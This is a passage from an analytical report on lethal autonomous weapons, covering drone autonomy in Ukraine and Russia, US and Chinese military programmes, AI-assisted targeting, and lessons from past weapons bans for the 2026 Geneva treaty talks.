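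Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that the drone is supposed to fly between programmed waypoints, then use its software to find, identify and attack a target. It has no radio link for Ukrainians to jam, and drone detectors that pick up control signals cannot detect it. Beskrestnov later said that Russia had begun using these drones on a mass scale around Zaporizhzhia, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*.

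If he is right, a major military power is using an autonomous weapon in large numbers, far from the warships and radar sites where earlier ones operated. The antenna missing from the wreckage shows that nobody was steering the drone by radio, but not how the drone chose its target. The same camera and computer could guide it to a single building that someone had picked before launch. Beskrestnov has also said that autonomous target selection is in the early stages of combat testing in both armies, which is hard to reconcile with use in large numbers.

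Other observers are more cautious. Autonomous Weapons Watch found that, as of August 2026, no weapon in routine use ran the whole sequence from detection to strike by itself, according to Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия*. CSIS says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later in the same paper warns that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

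The most detailed account of drones finding and killing people on their own comes from Ukraine, and it depends on the word of one drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovsky. In June 2026 he described a test from two years earlier, which New Scientist reported in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). He said ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they attacked anything they found in a set area. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

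The drones sent back no video. A piloted drone later flew over the area, and its operators concluded the quadcopters had hit several soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovsky, who had supplied the technology but was not present, said Ukraine had never adopted the method more widely. The defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. A weapon like this is fairly easy to build because it does not have to tell soldiers from civilians. For the same reason, it is lawful only where the commander has good reason to believe no civilians are present.

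TSN's *Как украинские дроны с ШИ впервые в истории сами решили убить оккупантов* adds that, according to company representatives, the Ukrainian government forbids AI in the final stage of an attack. They presumably meant the decision to strike, since target lock steers drones during that stage. Officials have been consulting the industry about relaxing the rule.

Ukraine and Russia clearly meet the test of responding to each other. Jamming led to drones that lock onto targets or are controlled through cables, and drones that send no radio signals evade the detectors that listen for them. Russian military theorists singled out Delta, the Ukrainian software that combines drone video and other reports into one map, as an advantage for Ukraine, and Moscow has urgently begun to build its own version. The two countries are in an arms race in drones, and autonomy is becoming one of the things they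 compete over. But because they were already at war, their rivalry is weak evidence for the 2015 letter's prediction that states at peace would do the same.

### The United States and China

American plans for autonomous weapons, and for drones in general, have expanded very quickly since the middle of 2025:

- **July 2025:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to achieve dominance in small drones by the end of 2027, and to give every squad cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*.
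- **Late 2025:** the Pentagon set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with a budget of $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 it requested about $54 billion for the group, 240 times as much.
- **January 2026:** in its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) called the transformation of warfare by AI "a race" and told the military to build on its lead over its adversaries.
- **June 2026:** a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons, and required a review every year after that.
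- **September 2026:** Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The next day the Army ordered the creation of its own command for autonomous systems, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 under an internal memo of 30 November, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026). The Pentagon plans to choose a nominee for commander by early January. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as shaky. The president can create the command without Congress, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special buying powers that Hegseth wants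 may require a new law, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

Congress may not grant the $54 billion request, and any new office that starts with almost no budget will show a large percentage increase. Even so, a government that asks for this much is making a serious effort. The whole American defence request for 2027 is $1.5 trillion, up from roughly $1 trillion. That increase would easily pass Wallace's test of total spending, but the autonomous warfare group accounts for only 3.6% of the request. Much of the rest would pay for munitions, ships and missile defence.

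It is less clear how many of these systems would choose their own targets. The Army wants several kinds of autonomous system in service by fiscal year 2028, including supply boats, reconnaissance systems and machines that clear minefields. These are autonomous in that they can work without a driver. The Army's list also includes artillery and combat vehicles, but soldiers could still pick the targets for those. American policy would let the Pentagon go further. A former official whose office rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomy explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (War on the Rocks, 2025) that the directive neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" for each use of force.

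American officials openly describe some of the build-up as a response to rivals. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In a 2025 memo, Hegseth complained that America's adversaries together produce millions of cheap drones a year. His case for the new command was more general. He named the preparations Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers beat a larger and more heavily armoured French army. He argued that cheap, precise weapons now threaten expensive aircraft and ships. He attributed the spread of such weapons to "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The United States would have to deal with that change even if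 China bought no autonomous weapons. In Richardson's equations, this motive is part of *g*.

The evidence on China is thinner. ynet's *ברית מפתיעה* reports that China is developing autonomous drone swarms and armed robots under a doctrine of algorithm-based warfare. China publishes its total defence budget, but not how much it spends on autonomous weapons or how fast that spending is growing. Its 2019 defence white paper predicted "intelligent warfare" four years before Replicator, so China's interest did not begin as a response to that programme.

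The United States is therefore building up quickly, partly in response to China, but how far China is responding to the United States is uncertain. This does not prove that an arms race is under way. The early years of one would look roughly like this from outside, but so would two countries adopting the same useful technology at the same time.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The best-known uses of AI in Gaza and Iran involve decision-support software, so they are evidence of competition in military AI but not of a race in autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) treats Israel's automated tools in Gaza separately from autonomous weapons and notes that only some of these tools use AI.

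One of these tools, Lavender, helped the Israeli army find and track thousands of people it linked to Hamas. The magazine +972, which revealed the system in 2024, reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name. Another, Habsora, proposes targets for air strikes. Common Dreams' *AI 'Must Be Governed,' Says UN Chief, Sounding Alarm Over Killer Robots* quotes an Israeli intelligence source as saying that such systems had turned the army into a "mass assassination factory".

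In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, and journalists have reported that the US military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Six officers working without a break could approve that many if each decision took 20 seconds. A person would still have selected every target, but would have had very little time to notice a mistake.

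An army could turn this software into part of an autonomous weapon by removing the officers who approve the targets. CSIS therefore wants the American definition to cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons against them without an operator, whether it runs on a drone or in a command post. In its view, the decision to kill will increasingly be made in command posts, which definitions focused on the drone overlook.

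### Are killer robots "already here"?

Three accounts from November 2026 appear to disagree about whether autonomous weapons are already in use. At the end of the Geneva conference, Tegmark said "Killer robots are already here", according to Antena 3, which cited The Guardian. A few days earlier, NPR had reported that the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza "are still controlled remotely by humans". Its story, which WGCU published as *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, cited experts who thought that weapons able to choose their own targets were months away. In an Associated Press story that CNA published as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in select cases, but they have not been widely deployed.

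Much of the difference comes from what each speaker counts. The table uses the Geneva expert group's working definition, which classifies weapons by what they can do.

| System | Who chooses the individual target in practice | Autonomous under the working definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Warship's missile-defence gun in automatic mode | Software | Yes |
| Drone that can only follow a target an operator has marked | Operator | No |
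| Drone with a search mode that its operators leave off | Operator | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area and attacks what it finds | Software | Yes |
| Software that lists targets for officers to approve | Officer | No |

Tegmark's statement has been true for decades if ships' guns count, although he surely had newer weapons in mind. NPR described how armies use their drones, not what the drones can do. A piloted drone with an unused search mode would therefore be consistent with both accounts.

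Other writers define autonomous weapons differently. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* refers to daily casualties from autonomous weapons in Ukraine, which is plausible if it counts drones with target lock. CSIS uses a much stricter standard of "end-to-end" autonomy, under which a drone must plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. A weapon could fail that standard and still be autonomous by the working definition.

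Differing definitions do not fully explain the disagreement, though. NPR's account is too sweeping if either the report of the 2024 Ukrainian test or the report of Russian drones without antennas is accurate. The Associated Press's account fits the available evidence best, but it would need revising if investigators confirmed that the Molniya drones around Zaporizhzhia choose their own targets.

### Libya and the spread to armed groups

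The 2015 letter predicted that autonomous weapons would spread through the black market to terrorists and warlords, and for a while the civil war in Libya looked like an early sign of this. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Libyan government forces had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 with piloted drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The panel named the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter about the size of a dinner plate. The Conversation's *Lethal autonomous weapons and World War III* quotes the panel's finding that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

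The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself, or that one had killed anyone. It described the weapons' programming but not a particular autonomous attack. The manufacturer's chief executive denied that the drone could attack autonomously. In a 2022 article, published in Romanian by Libertatea as *Roboții ucigași sunt deja pe front, posibil și în Ucraina*, the political scientists Robert Trager and Laura Luca pointed out how hard it is to tell whether a weapon's autonomous mode is on. No later evidence has settled the matter. New Scientist in effect treated the Libyan case as unproven when it called the Ukrainian test the first of its kind.

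Libya would be a poor example of the letter's prediction even if the drones did choose their targets. The government in Tripoli had UN recognition and received its drones from Turkey, an ally, not from a black market.

There is no confirmed case of an armed group using a drone that picks its own targets. Islamic State dropped grenades in Mosul from commercial quadcopters steered by pilots. The Houthis in Yemen have sent long-range drones against cities and ships, but such drones can fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch. In NPR's report from Geneva, human rights groups still described terrorists' use of autonomous weapons as a future danger.

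The letter's signatories were right that the necessary parts would become easier to get. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a target-lock module that fits many types of drone, and the Molniya drone's plywood and foam are available almost anywhere. Anyone who finds a drone that crashed without exploding can also take its computer. The signatories didn't say when autonomous weapons would spread to armed groups, so that prediction may still come true. For now, armed groups have little need for autonomy unless they face an army with powerful jammers.

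### What could still be pre-emptive

It is too late to regulate these weapons before anyone develops them, and probably too late to do so before anyone uses them to kill people. Brazil's delegate told the Geneva conference that autonomous weapons were already in use and that governments were late in writing rules. By most accounts, though, drones that search for people or vehicles are not yet in wide use, so a treaty could still pre-empt their widespread use. Rules to stop armed groups from acquiring them would be even more pre-emptive.

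Target lock has already spread too widely for this, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it anyway.

The remaining time could be short, because a drone with target lock already carries the camera and computer it would need to search for targets itself. Its owner could remove the operator's choice of target largely by changing the software. A country could convert thousands of drones in far less time than the years it needs to build a fleet of warships. Rivals can watch the shipyards, but outsiders might learn of the conversion only by examining wrecked drones.

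Diplomacy is slow by comparison. Negotiators in Geneva have until 2028 to work out an agreement, and states would then need more time to ratify it. The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command running by October 2027.

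## Why act early, and what past weapons bans show

Campaigners want governments to agree on rules early because diplomacy moves much more slowly than software changes. Brazil's delegate in Geneva spoke of a "narrow historical window of opportunity", and Chile's told the others to "act today. Now!", according to a post on the ICRC's blog (ICRC, 2019). The post's next question is whether acting early is necessary, or even achievable.

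### Fewer defenders, less knowledge

Once an army has adopted a weapon, many people have reasons to defend it. The manufacturer would lose contracts, officers have trained with it and written plans around it, and the treasury has already paid for the stockpile. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, surveyed attempts to control weapons from ancient India to the present, and think a ban can be easier before adoption because governments do not yet depend on the weapon for their security. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020) adds that people lose much of their influence over a technology once it is cheap and widely available.

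Armies also tend to use a weapon more widely than its defenders said they would. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) gives the example of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over an area. Before most governments banned them in 2008, defenders said an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in a desert, but armies fired them into populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

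The drawback of acting early is having to regulate with limited knowledge. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change how it develops but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, change has become slow and expensive.

Negotiators who act early may therefore define the weapon wrongly. At The Hague in 1899, governments banned projectiles that spread poisonous gas. In April 1915, at Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles. But it had already fired gas shells in October 1914 and January 1915, to little effect, so the loophole was mainly an excuse.

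An early ban may also forbid something useful. Arkin argues that robots could one day spare more civilians than soldiers do, and a permanent ban would prevent anyone from finding out whether he is right. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a 2015 comment in the Yale Law Journal, argues that supporters of a ban exaggerate the danger and underestimate how well regulation could address it.

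Opponents of a ban can always ask for more evidence, though. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) opens with a remark by Alfred Mahan, an American delegate in 1899, that people always call new weapons barbarous and then adopt them. Mahan opposed the ban on gas shells because nobody could yet prove that they were cruel, and the proof came later, when gas was used at Ypres.

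Careful wording can reduce the risk of a bad definition. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) distinguishes general wording from vague wording. A general term such as "poisonous gases" covers a broad category, and lawyers can usually tell whether a new substance belongs to it. A vague term has unclear limits, so each government can interpret it to suit itself. Canfil commissioned 450 national security lawyers to advise on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical technology. He randomly varied the treaty's precision, the technology's novelty and whether the client government wanted a permissive answer. General wording tended to make the lawyers agree, even when the technology was unprecedented or governments' interests clashed.

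By this standard "meaningful human control" looks vague, while a ban on weapons that select people as targets would be general.

The oldest modern ban also suggests that a rule can remain effective after its technical details become outdated. In 1868 European governments banned explosive bullets lighter than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire tracer rounds and small grenades that violate the rule's literal terms, but they have not commonly used bullets meant to explode inside a body. Scharre and Lamberth advise writing early rules around a weapon's intended purpose, because negotiators are unlikely to predict how it will be engineered.

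There may be a best time to regulate a weapon, neither too early nor too late. In *New Blog post*, the peace researcher Neil Renic places it at "viability", when people expect a battle-ready version very soon. In an Oxford University seminar, he distinguished rules made before a weapon's first use, during its early and limited use, and after long and wide use. Drones that search for their own targets are probably in early use in Ukraine, so the best time may just have passed.

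### The blinding-laser protocol

The ICRC wrote in June 2026 that "taking action early pays off." Its example was the 1995 CCW protocol that bans lasers designed to blind people, which is campaigners' favourite precedent.

Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue of lasers as weapons against people at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Two years later Sweden proposed a ban to UN disarmament bodies, but the proposal failed. An American military legal memorandum, which the ICRC includes in its online casebook, cited this failure as evidence that other countries did not want such a rule. Many governments thought the weapons were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991, and illustrated its public campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

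Governments found laser weapons harder to dismiss in early 1995, when two types appeared on the market. China had developed the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser that could injure eyes from two or three kilometres away. The US Army was working on a rifle-mounted laser.

The United States had defended such weapons and invested in them, but in 1995 its defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers intended to blind and backed the negotiations, and the Pentagon cancelled its programme. Lobbying by Human Rights Watch and others had some effect, and so did self-interest. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* says the ICRC warned the 1995 conference that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Experts at an earlier meeting had estimated that rich countries would have the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. As in the two-state game, the prospect of a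 short lead favoured restraint, and such arguments helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

The Americans also insisted on keeping their other lasers. The protocol that governments adopted that October is accordingly narrow:

- **It forbids** using laser weapons specifically designed to blind permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It protects the naked eye and the eye behind ordinary glasses, but not someone looking through binoculars.
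- **It permits** lasers that measure distance, guide weapons or damage an enemy's optical equipment, even if they blind someone by accident. It also permits "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, and lasers that kill.
- **It leaves out** development, production and possession, so a party may legally keep a blinding laser in a warehouse.

The protocol had 110 parties in July 2024, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Scharre and Lamberth say the ban has worked remarkably well, and there is no confirmed case of an army using a laser weapon that the protocol forbids. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding a crew with a laser, but the protocol allows dazzlers, which blind people only temporarily. Human Rights Watch exaggerated when it wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers, since the ZM-87 had been for sale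 20 years earlier.

Just Security objects that the ban rests on an assumption that may become outdated. The ICRC had argued that a blinded soldier could never recover and that no device could replace sight, but doctors are making progress on both treatments and devices. The protocol's drafters partly allowed for this by defining permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of sight, so the ban would cover fewer weapons if doctors learned to reverse the damage.

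### A model or a poor precedent?

Human Rights Watch offered the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons because diplomats had faced similar worries about blinding lasers. Many people found both kinds of weapon abhorrent. Both threatened civilians as well as soldiers, and both were cheap enough for terrorists and repressive governments to acquire. Lawyers disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited them. Some governments feared that a ban would hold back useful technology, but after 1995 armies kept using lasers to guide weapons, and laser eye surgery became routine.

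This last comparison is the most useful one for campaigners. Governments banned one use of lasers without halting research on other uses, which counters part of Vice's case against a ban.

Human Rights Watch acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have transformed war, while autonomous weapons might, and concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons was all the more urgent. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof replied that this difference makes governments less willing to agree to a ban. When they banned blinding lasers in 1995, they knew what they were giving up, because the weapon had limited and predictable effects and a dazzler could often do the same job. Autonomous weapons can act where no person could survive, or faster than a person could react, and governments do not know what else these weapons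 may be able to do.

Crootof combined her own historical study with one by Watts to list 12 traits that make a successful ban more likely. A weapon is easier to ban if, for example, it is ineffective, resembles weapons that governments already regulate, or causes needless suffering. She found that only one of the 12, an active civil society campaign, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. She thinks autonomous weapons have more in common with submarines and crossbows. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but European armies had widely adopted them by the end of the 12th century.

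In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, Sauer (2016) supports a ban but concedes that the comparison with blinding lasers "carries only so far", because autonomous weapons matter more to armies than those lasers did and because civilian companies are developing much of the technology.

Human Rights Watch and Crootof are partly answering different questions. If a weapon could transform war, campaigners have more reason to want a ban, but governments also have more reason to refuse one. Crootof has the better argument about what governments will accept. But she scores all autonomous weapons together, and most campaigners no longer ask for a ban on all of them. She still wanted governments to act, through a framework convention with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and proliferation.

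The protocol is even weaker evidence about arms races. In a memo published by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Mines Action Canada attributes part of the protocol's support to a desire to avoid an arms race, and says that the ban prevented mass proliferation. That may be true, but it is hard to tell how much the ban changed, because no race in blinding lasers had begun and Perry had renounced the weapon before governments adopted the protocol.

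### Rules that gave way in war

In 1899 governments also banned the dropping of explosives from balloons, for five years. Balloons could not bomb accurately, and the delegates set a time limit because they expected better airships soon. By 1907 several countries had them. The second Hague conference renewed the ban, but France, Germany and Italy, which had made progress in aviation, opposed it, and too few major powers ratified it for it to have much effect. Britain had refused to ratify the first ban, when Lord Wolseley, a senior commander, wanted the army to explore bombing from balloons. But by 1907 it supported renewal because it feared that air power would threaten its navy.

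Governments were able to agree in 1899 to ban dropping explosives from balloons because they saw little use for the weapon and were uncertain whom it would help. As aircraft improved, their positions came to depend on whom they expected it to help, and the ban did not last.

The 1907 conference also prohibited the bombardment of undefended towns "by whatever means". Rules of this kind, which allow bombing in some places and forbid it in others, held for a while even in the Second World War. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland could do little in return. But Britain could retaliate, and for nearly a year both Hitler and the British government tried to limit their bombing of each other's territory to military targets, although British bombers were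 so inaccurate that they often hit the surrounding city.

On the night of 24 August 1940, several German bomber crews lost their way and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Germany began the Blitz. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this collapse of restraint to accident, miscalculation and anger, since neither government had decided that it would gain from attacking cities.

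A two-tier treaty would carry a similar risk. If a drone that may lawfully hunt tanks hits a bus, the other side has to decide, possibly in the middle of a war, whether the strike was a malfunction or a violation.

Submarine crews, by contrast, could not obey the rules of naval warfare and still fight effectively. Russia had proposed a ban on submarines in 1899, but many delegates thought the boats would only defend coasts, and the conference rejected the proposal. Older naval law therefore applied, which required a warship to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to see the crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

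German submarines mostly followed these rules in the first months of the First World War. But Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on submarines that seemed to be pursuing them. In February 1915, Germany responded to a British blockade by declaring that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides limit such attacks, and Germany agreed but Britain refused. In May, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. Governments restated the old rules in the 1930s, but within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the US Navy ordered its submarines to ignore them.

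A rule that a person must approve every target could fail in the same way. When jamming cuts a drone's link, the drone would have to break off its attack just when its owner most wants it to continue.

### Gas and germs

After the First World War, governments renewed the gas ban that had failed at Ypres. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, though many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. All the major powers had chemical weapons when the Second World War began, but they hardly used them in battle. Germany murdered people with gas in the Holocaust but did not use it against armies that could retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons of its own.

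The law alone does not explain this restraint, since governments had also banned gas weapons before the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth point out that by 1939 generals knew gas would not win battles. Britain planned to use explosives on the beaches if Germany invaded, because it expected them to work better than gas. Each side also expected retaliation if it used gas.

The rule's simplicity also helped. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate can still settle on "no gas" because it avoids the questions that "some gas" raises about how much, where and against whom.

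The ban grew stronger after the war. As the Hoover Institution describes, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 extended it to production and possession and set up an organisation to carry out intrusive inspections. By 2023 the convention's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Syria still used gas against its own people, both before and after it joined.

Canfil contrasts the 1925 protocol, which has about 350 words, with the 1993 convention, which has more than 200 pages. He found that for five decades governments read the short text as covering new chemicals, but they had to amend the long one to bring in novichok, a type of nerve agent. The amendment changed the convention's lists of chemicals, which determine what states must declare. A separate clause already prohibited any toxic chemical as a weapon. Only the detailed lists had gone out of date, which supports Canfil's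 argument about wording.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and Jones cited it as a treaty that did good without enforcement. That may be true of most members, but the convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, which joined it while secretly building a huge biological weapons programme that continued into the 1990s. The United States, its main rival, had already given up its own biological weapons before the treaty, partly because it saw little use for them on the battlefield.

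The history of gas weapons gives campaigners a reason to act early even if they expect to fail. Negotiators in 1925 could build on the 1899 rule, and those in 1993 on the 1925 rule. Experts drafted rules on air warfare in 1923 that never came into force, but governments drew on them when they condemned bombing in the 1930s. In 1977, governments agreed on detailed limits. This benefit is real but slow, so it would not help the people whom autonomous weapons kill in the meantime, and it would do little to stop an arms race in the next ten years.

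### Treaties that did slow an arms race

The closest precedents for the Future of Life Institute's aim are treaties between rival powers, which campaigners mention less often. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, largely to avoid a ruinous building race. The treaty had no inspectors, perhaps because a battleship under construction was easy to see. It worked for about 14 years before Japan left, though the powers competed in cruisers, whose numbers it did not limit.

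The United States and the Soviet Union later limited missile defences, and in 1987 they banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Each agreement needed only two governments, and both could count missiles by satellite. The United States withdrew from the missile-defence agreement in 2002. It withdrew from the intermediate-range agreement in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it.

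For years, these treaties restrained states that distrusted each other, so sceptics would be wrong to claim that negotiation can never limit an arms race. But the treaties covered large, expensive objects that few countries could build. They also limited what states owned in peacetime, when governments are under less pressure to cheat than in war. A treaty on autonomous drones would have this advantage only if it covered possession as well as use.

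### Mines, cluster munitions and the withdrawals of 2025

Governments banned antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, long after armies had adopted both. These bans are the best evidence that acting late can be worthwhile. By then campaigners could point to thousands of maimed civilians, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons mostly have to describe harms that have not happened yet. More than 160 states joined the mine treaty, and its members have destroyed over 55 million stored mines. But Russia, China and the United States stayed out of both treaties.

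A treaty can influence states that never join it. The United States gradually stopped deploying antipersonnel mines and reduced its stocks, according to an NPR report published by WGCU. But this influence has limits. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, and Russia has used both extensively there.

Some members then left. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster-munition treaty. Later that year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. They argued that they could not give up a useful defensive weapon while Russia kept it. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although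 the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state complete its withdrawal while it is at war.

The withdrawals are a serious warning to anyone who hopes to control autonomous weapons without the major powers. These countries accepted the ban when a land war seemed unlikely and left when they feared an enemy that had never joined it. The great majority of members remained, so the mine treaty still protects many civilians, but it lost members where military competition was most intense.

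The treaty did at least slow rearmament, because Finland had destroyed about a million mines and would have to buy or make new ones. A government that left a treaty on autonomous weapons, however, might only need to reinstall software on drones it already owned.

### The conditions for a lasting ban

Scharre and Lamberth argue that the success of a weapons ban depends on whether it is desirable and feasible. A ban is desirable to governments if a weapon's horror, or the instability it causes, outweighs its military value. It is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can obey it, rivals can check each other's compliance, and few countries have to agree. Fear of retaliation keeps governments complying once war begins. Whether an agreement is legally binding seems to make little difference, since states have broken binding treaties and kept informal promises.

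Watts's criteria overlap with these. He found that weapons are harder to regulate when they are effective and already in wide use, or when they cause wounds that military hospitals know how to treat. Notorious weapons are easier to regulate. Efforts to regulate new weapons have had mixed results, and efforts to restrain disruptive ones have rarely succeeded. The following table applies the main conditions from all three studies to autonomous weapons.

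| Condition | Do autonomous weapons meet it? | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Low military value, or a good substitute | No | How much they add to drones with target lock |
| Unusual cruelty or danger to civilians | Partly: the wounds are ordinary, but a machine chooses the victim | Whether machines will kill more civilians than soldiers do |
| Armies do not yet depend on them | Partly: true of searching drones, false of ships' guns | How widely armies already use searching drones |
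| A simple, clear rule | Partly: governments share a working definition | Which weapons to ban, and what "human control" means |
| Armies can obey the rule in combat | Doubtful when jamming cuts the link | Whether limits set before launch are enough |
| Rivals can detect cheating | No | Whether new inspection methods could help |
| Few states have to agree | No | Whether restraining the largest producers would be enough |
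| Cheating brings retaliation in kind | Yes between strong rivals, no against weak ones | Little |
| Public concern and an active campaign | Yes | Whether concern would survive a rival's lead |

Autonomous weapons meet few of these conditions, but the count doesn't predict whether a ban would succeed. Scholars drew the conditions from a few cases whose outcomes they already knew, and nobody has shown how much weight each one deserves. Military value probably matters most. Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, concluded that states were unlikely to agree on a meaningful treaty soon, especially because they did not yet know how effective the weapons would be.

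States know more about autonomous weapons now, but this has not made them more willing to ban them. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* observes that few states will prohibit capabilities they see as the future of warfare, and CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States promises in its 2025 security strategy to dominate autonomous weapons. Detecting violations is also a basic difficulty. Communications of the ACM notes that an owner could remove the code that makes a robot lethal before an inspection, or add it afterwards.

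A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would score better than a ban on the whole class. The rule would be simpler, and armies could keep their missile defences and perhaps their autonomous tank-hunters. But they would still have to give up something they want. Soldiers on foot are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine, and Kokhanovsky's ten quadcopters, if his account is accurate, were built to find them. Dazzlers gave armies a milder alternative to blinding lasers, but they have no such alternative for this job.

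## What a treaty would prohibit and how compliance could be checked

Diplomats in Geneva have agreed on much of what a treaty might contain, but not on a ban on weapons that target people. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of "elements for an instrument". These are a non-binding basis for an agreement that negotiators have until 2028 to write.

### The September 2026 elements

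The elements begin with the working definition, which covers both a warship's missile-defence gun and a drone that searches for targets. The later rules therefore apply to the gun, though the definition does not outlaw it. States could still narrow the definition. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and missile defences would be an obvious candidate.

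Next come the prohibitions, the upper tier of the two-tier approach. Under the December draft, states could never use autonomous weapons that:

- cause unnecessary suffering, are indiscriminate by nature, or could not comply with humanitarian law for some other reason;
- have effects that their users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires;
- attack civilians or civilian property.

Most of this is already law for every weapon. A commander may not attack civilians with a rifle or an autonomous drone. The ban on unpredictable effects is more useful because it specifies what an army must know before launch. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists it among the provisions that states must keep.

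The adopted elements seem not to have kept this ban. A week after the adoption, Brazil's delegate said that the final version failed to recognise it and had diluted the other prohibitions, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France and Spain nevertheless said that the elements preserve the two-tier approach. The two tiers do remain in form, but the upper one appears to add very little to existing law.

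The lower tier covers weapons that states may use under conditions, above all that people exercise judgement over them. The December draft listed five measures:

1. Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses whether its use is legal.
2. Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
3. Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement.
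4. Make sure that someone can switch it off in time, or that it can disable itself.
5. Confine it to a defined area and to military objects.

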